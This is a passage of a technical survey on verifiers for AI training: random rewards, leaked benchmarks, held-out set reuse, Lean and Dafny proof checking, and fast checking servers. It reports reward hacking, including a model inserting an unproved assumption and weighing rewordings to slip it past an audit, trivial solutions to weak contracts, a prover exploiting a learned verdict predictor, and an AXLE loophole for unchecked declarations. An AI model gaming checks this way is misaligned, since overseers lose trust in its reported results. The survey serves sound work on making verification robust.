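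In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason coin flips encourage a habit. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, but a word with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002, so the rule favours what the model already does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to teach a model anything useful, and found gains in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that coin flips harm a stronger model less because it produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by accident.

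Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, and only accurate rewards gave steady improvement on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards switch a model trained on leaked questions from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The original results fit this account fairly well. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the rewards that ignored the right answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

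Leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of one OLMo model, one saved at the end of its main training and the other shortly after the start of a later stage that used more mathematics and other selected text. Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, that version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. Everything else was identical, so the difference must come from the models.

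The instructions mattered too. When the researchers replaced the questions with meaningless text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best score among 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Training seems to have made it easier for the model to use an ability it already had, and the instruction seems to have been enough to trigger that ability.

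Coin flips usually had little effect but occasionally had a large one, and the most striking of these figures come from the best of many runs. The later OLMo model went from 13.5% to 80.0% in one run, but its average gain in that setting was the 4.5 points above.

A rising score is weak evidence that a verifier works. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing training with the verifier to training on random rewards and on rewards for format alone, using more than one family of models and questions newer than the models. This would change common practice, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

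### Scoring on a held-out set again and again

A held-out set gives a fair estimate of a program's accuracy only if the program was built without any information from that set. Each score an agent sees reveals a little about the labels. Suppose a set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and an agent submits 100 lists of random guesses. By chance, some lists score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The agent reverses every list that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100. The vote will be right on about 60% of the held-out examples but only about 50% of new ones, because the guesses were random.

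The reusable holdout of 2015 limits what each score reveals. Its algorithm compares the program's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out labels. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts this against a fixed budget. In the guessing example, most lists would score about the same on both sets, so the submitter would rarely learn which ones had matched the held-out labels by chance. The drawbacks are that the noise hides small real improvements and the budget eventually runs out.

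If an agent keeps every change that raises its score on a validation set, a held-out set used during development, the score can rise without any real improvement, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the set. Suppose the set has 1,000 examples and the agent tries 200 useless changes, each of which alters the result on 50 examples, as often for the better as for the worse. The standard deviation of the change in score is √50 examples, or 0.7 percentage points, so the best of the 200 changes will appear to gain about 1.9 points. The agent keeps that change and starts looking for the next one. Agents need a second set that is scored only once, like the one in the Kaggle competitions described earlier, and it should be stored where they can't read it.

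Selection by score is less of a problem when the score is exact. Ding and colleagues describe FunSearch, which used a program to evaluate mathematical constructions proposed by a language model. If such a program checks that a construction is valid and measures its size, the highest-scoring of a million attempts really is the best of them, because the score, unlike a trained model's accuracy, doesn't depend on a sample.

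Readers of an agent's reported result often can't tell how many attempts it was selected from. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. A two-point gain is weaker evidence of a real improvement when it is selected from 200 attempts than from three, so reports should give the number of scored attempts with every such result.

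Limits on scoring don't help if the model already saw the answers in training. A model that has memorised 40% of a test and can solve 30% of the rest scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%. Using the test as a reward has the same problem, because a remembered answer gets the same reward as one the model worked out. Questions written after the model's training data was collected avoid this until later models train on them. Generated problems, like the arithmetic that Wu and colleagues used, can stay new indefinitely, but only for tasks where a program can already compute the right answer.

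## How does Lean check a proof, and what can an agent learn from the result?

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a theorem. Unlike an answer key, it doesn't require anyone to know the answer already, so it can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. When a proof fails, Lean reports what is still missing.

### From statement to kernel

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, start with a short theorem: the square root of the product of two non-negative numbers is at most their average. With new variable names and a proof, it looks like this:

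```
theorem sqrt_le_average (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  refine Real.sqrt_le_iff.mpr ⟨?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The first two lines contain the statement. It introduces two real numbers, x and y, and two hypotheses, hx and hy, that neither number is negative. The conclusion comes after the last standalone colon. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here a tactic script.

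The first tactic applies a library theorem, which says that √s ≤ t exactly when 0 ≤ t and s ≤ t². The marks `?_` leave gaps for the proofs of these two conditions, so two goals remain:

1. 0 ≤ (x + y)/2
2. xy ≤ ((x + y)/2)²

The tactic `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, proves goal 1 from hx and hy. Goal 2 needs the hint that (x − y)² is never negative. The two sides of the goal differ by (x − y)²/4, so this hint is enough for `nlinarith`, a related tactic that also handles products.

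The next stage is elaboration. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Terms*, the elaborator translates what the user wrote into a minimal core language, which the kernel then checks. The tactic script becomes a single expression, called a proof term. Simplified, the proof term here is:

```
Real.sqrt_le_iff.mpr (And.intro first second)
```

`first` and `second` stand for the longer expressions that the arithmetic tactics produced. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof that both conditions hold.

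In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type, so the kernel can check a proof much as a compiler checks that a function returns a value in metres per second. It determines what `And.intro first second` proves, then checks that this matches what the library theorem requires and that applying the theorem gives the inequality in the statement. If `second` proved only that xy ≤ (x + y)², the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

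*Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that nobody has to trust the tactics that produced a proof term, because the kernel checks the finished term. An agent can therefore find a proof by any method, including guessing. Bugs in the kernel itself are a separate problem, which a later section covers.

### `sorry`, axioms and Mathlib

Lean gives only a warning when a proof contains the placeholder `sorry`. The placeholder uses an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. According to Lean's documentation, this axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove anything. In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kyle Miller points out that people treat `sorry` as an unfinished proof only by convention.

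A theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma also compiles, but it too depends on `sorryAx`. Lean tracks these dependencies, and the command `#print axioms` lists them, as The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes. A harness can run this command on the final theorem and reject the proof if it uses an unexpected axiom. Three axioms are normal in mathematics. One lets a proof choose an element of any non-empty type, another makes logically equivalent statements equal, and the third is needed to treat related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as equal.

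The real numbers, the theorem about square roots and both arithmetic tactics in the example come from Mathlib. The library had more than two million lines by 2025, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT. A proof can be short if the right theorem is already in Mathlib, but the agent has to find the theorem's exact name and form, so many agents have a tool that searches the library.

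### What Lean reports midway

Suppose the agent tries `linarith` on goal 2, without the hint. Lean reports an error on that line, where the state of the proof is:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 ≤ x
hy : 0 ≤ y
⊢ x * y ≤ ((x + y) / 2) ^ 2
```

The first three lines list what the proof can use, and the goal follows the symbol ⊢ on the last line. The agent can learn from this report that the rest of the proof works and that what remains is an inequality with no square root. From a bare "fail", it would learn only that something in the file was wrong. If the agent had misspelled `sq_nonneg`, Lean would have reported an unknown name, and the sensible response would have been to search Mathlib.

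The goals don't show whether the plan can work. The agent might try to prove the theorem in two steps, √(xy) ≤ x and x ≤ (x + y)/2. Lean accepts this plan because the two inequalities together would imply the theorem. But if x = 1 and y = 4, the first inequality becomes 2 ≤ 1, which is false. Lean doesn't indicate that this goal is false, so the agent could use its whole budget trying to prove it.

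### Repair, subgoals and speculative steps

The simplest way to use this feedback is to write a whole proof, read the errors and try again. Yao tested this on 423 Lean tasks, each asking for a program and a proof that it meets a fixed specification. An older harness gave GPT-5.4 five attempts at each task. Each time, the model saw only its latest code and the errors, and it answered without reasoning first. It solved 24.6% of the tasks.

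Yao then let the model reason, keep the whole conversation and search Mathlib. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within 10 calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. In the first 10 calls it submitted fewer than four times and made about five searches per submission, so the gain did not come from running Lean more often. Yao made all three changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

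On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved 32.3% after 20 calls and 67.7% after 30. Yao suggests that the agent may have stuck with its first strategy for too long. Yao therefore built a tree search in which a parent agent gave several subagents different strategies, let each work for up to five turns, and could then choose a partial proof to build on. With the same limit of 50 calls, the tree search did worse than the single agent. It solved 67.8% of all tasks and 32.3% of the hardest group, where the single agent had solved 87.1%. A later design, which branched from the subagents' full conversations, used fewer tokens and solved more tasks of medium difficulty, but the single agent still did better on the hardest ones.

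Another MIT master's thesis from May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), splits the proof itself into subgoals. A model first attempts a complete proof. If Lean rejects it, a model writes a sketch that states intermediate claims and leaves their proofs as `sorry`. Each claim becomes a separate theorem, which the system proves, repairs or splits again. Finally, the system combines the pieces and has Lean check the whole proof, since pieces that work separately may not fit together.

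In one task, the program had to join two arrays. Simple repair failed, while the recursive system split the proof into three claims and then combined them. The claims covered the length of the result, the items from the left array and the items from the right array.

Tan used GPT-5.3 Codex throughout. The "reviser" in the table is a model that judges whether to keep repairing a proof, split it further or give up.

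| Tasks | Method | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 pilot tasks | Direct repair | 12 (46.2%) | $1.57 |
| 26 pilot tasks | Direct repair with tools | 6 (23.1%) | – |
| 26 pilot tasks | Recursive, with tools | 17 (65.4%) | $2.56 |
| 26 pilot tasks | Recursive, with reviser | 18 (69.2%) | $7.37 |
| 42 hard tasks | Recursive, with tools and reviser | 7 (16.7%) | $42.70 |
| 30 Dalek-Bench tasks | Direct repair | 3 (10.0%) | $2.92 |
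| 30 Dalek-Bench tasks | Direct repair with tools | 5 (16.7%) | $41.51 |
| 30 Dalek-Bench tasks | Recursive, with tools and reviser | 2 (6.7%) | $63.76 |

The rise from 46.2% to 69.2% represents six more tasks solved, from a small set that Tan chose because an earlier run had failed on them. The system that solved 18 tasks cost about $89 more in total than the recursive system that solved 17, though Tan warns that some runs did not record all their spending.

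Tools alone did not help on the pilot tasks or on a larger set of 187 tasks, where the score fell from 117 to 109. Tan concludes that tools give the agent more ways to waste effort unless something controls when it uses them. Another possible explanation is that the agent had fewer chances to write a proof, because the runs with tools made less than half as many calls to the model. Yao's agent did much better with a search tool, although it had other advantages too.

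Dalek-Bench is closer to real work. Its tasks come from a Rust cryptography library translated into Lean by software, and the agent has to prove several supporting lemmas before the main theorem. The recursive system often spent its budget on unproductive subgoals. Tan describes its run on this benchmark as partial, so its reported score and cost may both be too low. Still, none of the methods solved more than five of the 30 tasks.

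An agent can also test single proof steps with Lean Beam, which extends the protocol that editors use to communicate with Lean. The agent can try a tactic at a given position without changing the file. For goal 2 above, it could try `linarith`, `nlinarith`, and `nlinarith` with the hint in parallel, and keep whichever works. Without Beam, it would have to create scratch files or rebuild the project for each attempt. Beam can also list the `sorry`s and errors left in a file. It is experimental and not an official Lean product. Its developers say they have found it useful for repairing and searching for proofs, but a comparison of solve rates would be better evidence.

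### Dafny and automatic proofs

Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes a contract for each piece of code, and a verifier tries to prove automatically that the code keeps it. This method finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
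  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, a condition callers must satisfy, and here it means the array can't be empty. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a condition the method must satisfy, and here it means no item is larger than m. A full contract would also require m to be in the array. Dafny turns the code and contract into logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to a solver, a program that proves them without a tactic script.

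The solver usually needs an `invariant` to verify a loop. This is a claim that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The important invariant here is that m is at least as large as every item examined so far. When the loop ends, it has examined every item, so the postcondition follows. If the programmer leaves this invariant out, Dafny rejects the method even though the code is right. The agent can correct this false fail by adding the invariant, without changing the code.

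F* is another language that combines programs with largely automatic proofs. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* recommends closed feedback loops, in which an agent repeatedly checks partial solutions until it has finished, with automatic checks wherever possible. Its example is the lemma that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The rubric, or standard for success, is that F* accepts a proof of the fixed statement. A template guides the agent towards a solution, and can include the right command to run and an option that turns every unproved assumption into an error.

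The audit checks whether the agent changed any definitions, whether it ran the right command, and whether its function turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. The last check is needed because a function that returns every list unchanged would also satisfy the lemma. F*'s guide reports that agents working to expert-written specifications produced a change of 253 commits across hundreds of files. F*'s developers used the existing tools for this work and are only considering how to adapt them for agents.

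### Training on the verifier's diagnostics

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the verifier's error reports to set the reward in training. In the code generation task, the agent gets a contract and writes both the code and the annotations the verifier needs, such as invariants. In the annotation repair task, it gets correct code and writes only the annotations. The agent has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, run the code and submit, and its best submission counts.

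If every attempt in a group fails, a pass-or-fail reward teaches the model nothing. Ma and colleagues instead give partial credit for each category of proof obligation, such as postconditions or array bounds:

credit = max(0, obligations − failures) / obligations

The obligation ratio is a weighted average of these credits. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks such as array bounds have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has three postconditions and one bounds check. An attempt that fails only one postcondition gets (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.78, while an attempt that meets only the bounds check gets 0.33. A pass-or-fail reward would give both 0. The number of obligations comes from the original task, so the agent can't raise its ratio by adding the trivial invariant "true".

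Annotation repair also has hidden probes, which are facts from a known proof that the verifier tries to derive from the agent's annotations. Ma and colleagues drop facts that the verifier can derive without any annotations. This leaves no probes for most tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs.

One annotation repair task shows how the diagnostics help. The program counts how often a value occurs in an array and reports whether it occurs exactly once. The model first proposed the invariant that the count never exceeds 1, and Dafny reported that the loop does not maintain it. The model replaced it with the invariant that the program's answer is "true" exactly when the count is 1, and two turns later it had a complete proof. Its obligation ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.67 and then to 1.

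A program that verifies earns 2 extra points, but only if it passes an integrity audit. The audit compares the contract with the original clause by clause, and looks for commands such as `assume`, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof. The resulting scores are:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified with the original contract | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof with the original contract | 0 to 1 |
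| Verified after changing the contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption added | −2 or less |

In one episode, no program could have met the contract. The model worked this out and added an assumption, and the verifier reported complete success. The audit penalized this, and on the next turn the model considered whether different wording would get an assumption past the check.

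Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. After training, the rate for the largest model fell almost to zero. However, this rate comes from the same audit, so it doesn't include submissions that exploit loopholes the audit doesn't look for.

### How much the graded reward helped

The table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that Qwen3.6-35B, the largest model, completed with a valid proof.

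| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating known proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

In code generation, the model solved 28 more of the 124 tasks when trained with the graded reward than with pass-or-fail, but in annotation repair it solved only about two more of 129. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gap to groups in which every attempt fails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in both settings, which suggests that such groups were about equally common. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

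Ma and colleagues tested each method on the held-out tasks every five steps, and they report the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that scored best on those same tasks. This probably raises all the scores by a few points, but it can't account for a gain of 27.

Part of the code generation result comes from a second model, trained on annotation repair and then frozen. It rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the better of the two versions counts. Without the second model, the trained model reached 88.7% instead of 93.5%. Smaller models gained less from training, with the 14-billion-parameter model going from 41.8% to 50.0%.

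The trained model does better when it has to write the code as well. Ma and colleagues take its low annotation repair score as a sign that proofs are still its weak point. An agent that writes its own code can also choose a version that is easy to prove correct, and the trained model had the specialist's help in code generation.

SWE-Proof, the other benchmark, takes bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and asks for a small Python program that models the correct behaviour, with a proof in the Nagini verifier. Training raised the code generation score from 56.3% to 100%, or to 87.5% without the specialist. Annotation repair rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, which is good evidence that partial credit can get training started when almost nothing verifies. Partial credit wasn't enough for the smaller models, which never scored above 3.4%.

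The 100% refers to proofs about the model program, and the agent had not yet changed the project's own code. Ma and colleagues therefore continued training on a task that also required a patch, which they graded with the project's hidden tests. The checkpoint trained on SWE-Proof code generation resolved 59.6% of the held-out issues before this training and 72.5% after it. The reward included the hidden-test results and every run required a proof, so the experiment can't show whether writing the proof helped with the patch.

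The trained models also improved on three collections of problems that were not used in training. In Verus, a verifier for Rust that was absent from training, the code generation score rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### A rising reward without real solutions

Tan also trained models on Dafny, and the results looked excellent at first. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, and the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. An average of 0.581 means that at least 53% of the programs verified, even if all the others compiled.

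Many of those programs may not have solved the intended problem. Tan looked closely at five tasks and found that the model often returned something trivial. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract included a function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it. Both programs met their contracts, so Dafny was right to accept them. Tan does not estimate how common such solutions were across all 265 held-out tasks, so the number of real solutions behind the 0.581 is unknown.

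Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out tasks with weak contracts, contracts that gave away the answer, or problems that were too easy. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. A new training run on these reached an average reward of 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

Tan trained a model that could make up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's errors after each failure. It solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% by the end. Tan's abstract instead reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those two figures come from different systems. The earlier model had 7 billion parameters and one attempt per task, while the later one had 30 billion parameters and up to four attempts. The 9.7% is also an average reward, taken from the end of a run after performance had already declined.

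The later model made little use of the feedback. In a sample of held-out runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, and the other three came after Dafny had reported an error. In more than half of the training runs that failed at first, the model's edits later shrank to empty or nearly empty. Training had mostly taught the model to write better first attempts. The model in Ma and colleagues' study learned much more about repair. On SWE-Proof code generation, the share of runs that ended in a valid proof after a failed first submission rose from 27.6% to 89.3%. That model was stronger and had 20 turns, so the graded reward was only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

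### What a proof costs

Tan reports that the ratio of proof to code was often between 3:1 and 10:1 in published projects where people wrote the proofs. For agents, the most useful figure would be the ratio of tokens spent proving a program to tokens spent writing and testing it, for the same model and task. Yao's and Tan's cost figures combine the code and the proof, so they do not give this ratio.

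The cost of proved code varies widely. GPT-5.4 used an average of 52,000 tokens per task in Yao's 50-call runs, but 139,000 on the hardest group. In the 10-call runs, each solved task cost about $0.26 at list prices, excluding any charge for rereading earlier parts of the conversation. Tan's hard tasks cost more than 160 times as much per solution. Failed tasks also cost money, so a low success rate raises the cost of each proof.

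The earlier Verina result comes closest to a direct comparison. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's programs passed their tests, but only 15% also came with a proof. Yao's GPT-5.4 agent later solved 96.3% of 189 Verina tasks, using an average of 45,000 tokens per task. The two experiments used different models and methods, but they suggest that the extra effort needed for a proof is falling quickly for small, self-contained programs. Dalek-Bench gives little reason to expect the same yet for whole libraries, where changing the code can also mean repairing proofs that already worked.

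## How can checkers run fast enough for agents?

Checking each proof attempt also takes processor time. A mathematician working in an editor hardly notices this, because Lean loads Mathlib once and keeps running. But a training run that starts a new Lean process for each attempt reloads the library every time, and each process uses memory. A tactic can search almost without limit, so some attempts would run for hours if the harness didn't stop them after a fixed time.

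Team Math-AI's *MathCode* (2026), a mathematical agent that runs in a terminal, needs about 30 seconds to check a file with a cold start and about 0.4 seconds once Lean is warmed up. If a training run makes a million checks a day and each keeps one processor core busy, it needs

1,000,000 × 30 s / 86,400 s = 347 cores

with cold starts, and about 5 cores with a warm Lean. Both figures assume that every check takes the same time, which real checks don't.

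Slow checks also hold up training, because the model can't learn from a batch until the checks finish. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter prover on batches of 1,024 proofs in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*. With 64 Lean processes running in parallel, checking took about 420 seconds of each 1,050-second training step.

They stopped any check that ran longer than 60 seconds and gave that proof no reward. When they later reran 870 of these timeouts with a limit of 600 seconds, 797 finished, and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid proofs. The 60-second limit had therefore rejected valid proofs in about 2% of all the attempts examined. These errors only affect proofs that are slow to check, so training may teach a model to avoid long calculations even when they are the right approach.

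### Kimina: keeping Lean loaded

*Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé et al., 2025) describes a server that keeps a pool of Lean processes running, one per core. When a file arrives, the server separates its header, which lists the imported libraries, from its body. It then looks for an idle process that has already loaded that header and sends it only the body. When the pool needs room for a new header, the server drops the one that has gone unused the longest.

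On 64 cores, the server checked 9,419 proofs in 7 minutes 56 seconds when it reused imports and in 15 minutes 28 seconds when it didn't. Dos Santos and colleagues report these results as 0.051 and 0.099 seconds per proof, dividing the time for the whole batch by the number of proofs. Each proof occupied a core for about 64 times as long, or 3.2 seconds with reuse and 6.3 without. Reuse thus saved about 3 seconds per proof, much less than in MathCode's account, perhaps because a busy server already has Mathlib's files in memory.

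The server ran 3.7 times faster on 32 cores than on 8, close to the ideal factor of 4, but only 1.5 times faster on 64 cores than on 32. The next best tool, LeanInteract, took 12 minutes 56 seconds on 64 cores. The test used only valid proofs, so it did not measure how well the server handles the many broken proofs in a real training batch, some of which run until the time limit.

### Harmonic: any machine can continue the proof

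Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, searches for proofs one tactic at a time. From a given goal it tries several tactics, each of which may leave new goals, and the attempts form a tree. To continue a branch, Lean needs the proof state at that point.

Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes several attempts to spread this work over many machines. Harmonic rents preemptible machines, which are cheap because the cloud provider can take them back at any time. The first networked version stored each proof state on the machine that produced it, so a client had to keep returning to the same machine. Some machines became overloaded, and a client that lost its connection could not easily resume.

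In the second version, the machine compressed the state to about 8% of its original size and sent it back with the answer. The client included the state in its next request, so any machine could handle that request. This made the service stateless, but requests still had no common queue, and Harmonic couldn't tell how many machines it needed.

The third version added a router with a single queue. Each machine connects to the router, which sends requests to whichever cores are idle. If a machine disappears, the router gives its unfinished requests to another. When the queue holds at least a minute's work, a script sets the number of machines to

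(requests finished in the last minute + queue length / 5) / requests finished per machine in that minute

where 5 is the number of minutes in which the queue should clear. If 10 machines finished 2,000 requests and 12,000 are waiting, the script asks for (2,000 + 2,400)/200 = 22 machines. Growing from 1 to 100 units of capacity used to take two hours and now takes 10 minutes.

During the International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors, using 95–100% of their capacity. That is over a thousand times what a million cold starts a day would need. Much of the difference probably comes from the tree search, in which most requests test a single step that never becomes part of a proof. These figures show that the service can grow, but Harmonic doesn't give the total cost or the number of proofs checked, so the cost per proof is unknown.

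Step-by-step checks guide the search, and a fuller check at the end decides whether a proof is accepted. According to *Aristotle* (2025), the system writes each proof it finds to a self-contained file, then runs the whole file through Lean to check for kernel errors and unexpected axioms. Tan's recursive system, which used Kimina, also ended with a full check.

### AXLE: stricter checks and separate processes

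*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a free cloud service from Axiom Math that has handled over 500 million requests. For its strict check, the client sends a proof and a separate file stating the theorem to be proved. AXLE rejects the proof if its theorem statement differs from the one in the file, if it contains `sorry`, if it uses an axiom beyond the three standard ones, or if it includes code marked "unsafe", which can bypass the kernel.

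Each request runs in its own process, with no network access and no permission to write files. In a shared process, one proof could change a setting that affects the next proof, or crash Lean for every waiting request. Xin and colleagues measured how much this isolation slows checking, using ordinary compile checks of 5,000 competition proofs on an 8-core machine. The last column below is calculated from the number of proofs per second.

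| System | Median time | Proofs per second | Cores for a million checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Lean process for each proof | 5.14 s | 1.03 | 90 |
| Kimina | 0.75 s | 2.13 | 43 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 2.09 | 44 |

All three systems gave the same verdict on every proof. Isolation added 0.3 seconds to the median time but reduced the number of proofs per second by only 2%.

Keeping Mathlib loaded cut the median time to about a seventh but only doubled the number of proofs per second, because slow proofs take up most of the processor time and gain little from a faster start. On Kimina, the average proof used 3.8 seconds of a core's time, five times the median. Capacity estimates based on the median time, such as the calculation that gave 5 cores, are therefore far too low.

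The strict check is harder to make fast. On 1,000 requests from AXLE's own users, AXLE took a median of 0.97 seconds, another checker, SafeVerify, took 10.1, and Lean's comparator took 95.7. AXLE handled about 16 times as many requests per second as comparator. Comparator and SafeVerify are slower mainly because they reload the imports and pass every declaration through the kernel again. AXLE skips the second kernel pass and assumes that everything in the file reached Lean in the normal way, so a proof that uses Lean's own programming features to insert an unchecked declaration could pass.

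Comparator returned a verdict within ten minutes on 938 of the requests, and AXLE gave the same verdict on all of them, 58 passes and 880 fails. SafeVerify's verdict differed from AXLE's on seven requests, all valid proofs that SafeVerify rejected because of a mismatch in hidden names.

Finding no false passes among 880 rejected proofs is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false passes in a million wrong attempts. The requests also came from users who mostly wanted correct proofs. AXLE's check is a sensible choice for training and search, and comparator for results that people will rely on.

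AXLE also has tools that reduce the work of fixing proofs that are nearly right. In one example, a proof about greatest common divisors failed, and AXLE turned its two intermediate claims into separate lemmas. A model proved one, a repair tool proved the other with a single tactic, and AXLE merged the pieces. This took two calls to a model. But AXLE doesn't store proof state between requests, so it doesn't suit a search like Harmonic's. Its public version also doesn't generally accept projects with several files.

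### Why versions matter

Lean and Mathlib change often. A proof that worked with last year's version may fail because a library theorem has a new name or a tactic no longer proves something it used to.

Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching Mathlib, changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repair, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

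Version mismatches cause false fails. A model trained on old proofs uses old names and gets errors unrelated to its mathematics. AXLE lets each request choose a version of Lean and Mathlib. *Prove2Me* (2026), the platform on which the Fermat agents worked, has agents install the same versions as its server, so a proof that passes locally should also pass there. Milikic and colleagues used a Lean version from January 2025 to match an existing collection of proofs. That makes results comparable, but the model also learns to write for a library version that most people have stopped using.

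### Predicting the verdict

Milikic and colleagues shortened the wait for Lean by having language models predict its verdicts. The first model outputs "true" or "false" for a proof. If the output is "true", a second model copies the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. A predicted error counts as a rejection. On proofs from three public provers, the two models together matched Lean's verdict 87.8% of the time.

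The predictions take about 90 seconds per batch, on the GPUs that also run the prover. The harness then keeps the verdicts Lean has already returned (about 43% of the total), uses predictions for the rest and cancels the unfinished checks. The table compares this with training on Lean's verdicts alone, using 488 competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark. Lean checked all the final proofs.

| Source of rewards | Step time | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
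|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 s | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 s | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean and predictions | 720 s | 62.2% | 72.4% |

Predictions cut the time by 31% with almost no loss of accuracy, and worked better than giving Lean less time. But more than half of the rewards then came from a soft verifier, and the prover began to exploit it. The share of wrong proofs that the predictors accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. With a smaller and simpler predictor, the share reached 99.6%. The rise had slowed by the end of the better run, but a longer run might have gone differently.

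More processors might have made the predictions unnecessary. Milikic and colleagues found that going from 64 to 96 Lean processes raised throughput by less than 1%, and suggest that the slowest checks limit throughput. But each proof had a limit of 60 seconds, so the slowest checks can hardly explain a wait of 420 seconds. The extra processes may have shared the same cores. AXLE's throughput also stopped rising when 16 requests ran on 8 cores. Other groups have used 640 cores or more for checking, and they would probably gain less from predictions.

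It is safer to use the predictors to decide which proofs Lean should check first, because a bad prediction then wastes a check but can't create a false pass. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, checking only the highest-ranked attempt at each problem found a valid proof for 57.2% of the problems that had one, compared with 47.9% when the attempt was chosen at random.

### Test suites

A Lean server can load one library for nearly all users, but each software project needs its own environment, with the right language version and packages and sometimes a running database. Setting this up can take longer than running the tests. Suppose the set-up takes 10 minutes and the tests take one. If an agent makes 64 attempts and the harness rebuilds the environment each time, the total is 704 minutes. If the harness builds it once, saves it as a container image (a snapshot of the files a program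 needs) and starts every attempt from a fresh copy, the total is 74 minutes plus a little time for copying.

Fresh copies also prevent a file left behind by one attempt from affecting whether the next one passes. Each copy needs limits on time, memory and the number of processes to prevent crashes like the one in SWE-Bench Pro.

A harness can save more time by caching, such as reusing the compiled form of files that the agent hasn't changed. This is safe only if the harness also checks that nothing those files depend on has changed. If an agent changes a shared function and the harness reuses an old test result for code that calls it, the harness may report a pass for code that now fails.

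Checkers can also save time by running a sample of the tests first and the rest only on attempts that pass. Suppose a suite takes 10 minutes, 90 of 100 attempts are wrong, and a one-minute sample of the tests catches 72 of the wrong ones. Running every test on every attempt takes 1,000 minutes. Running the sample first takes 100 minutes, and running the other nine minutes of tests on the 28 attempts that pass takes 252, for a total of 352. The final verdicts are the same because an attempt that fails one test fails the suite.

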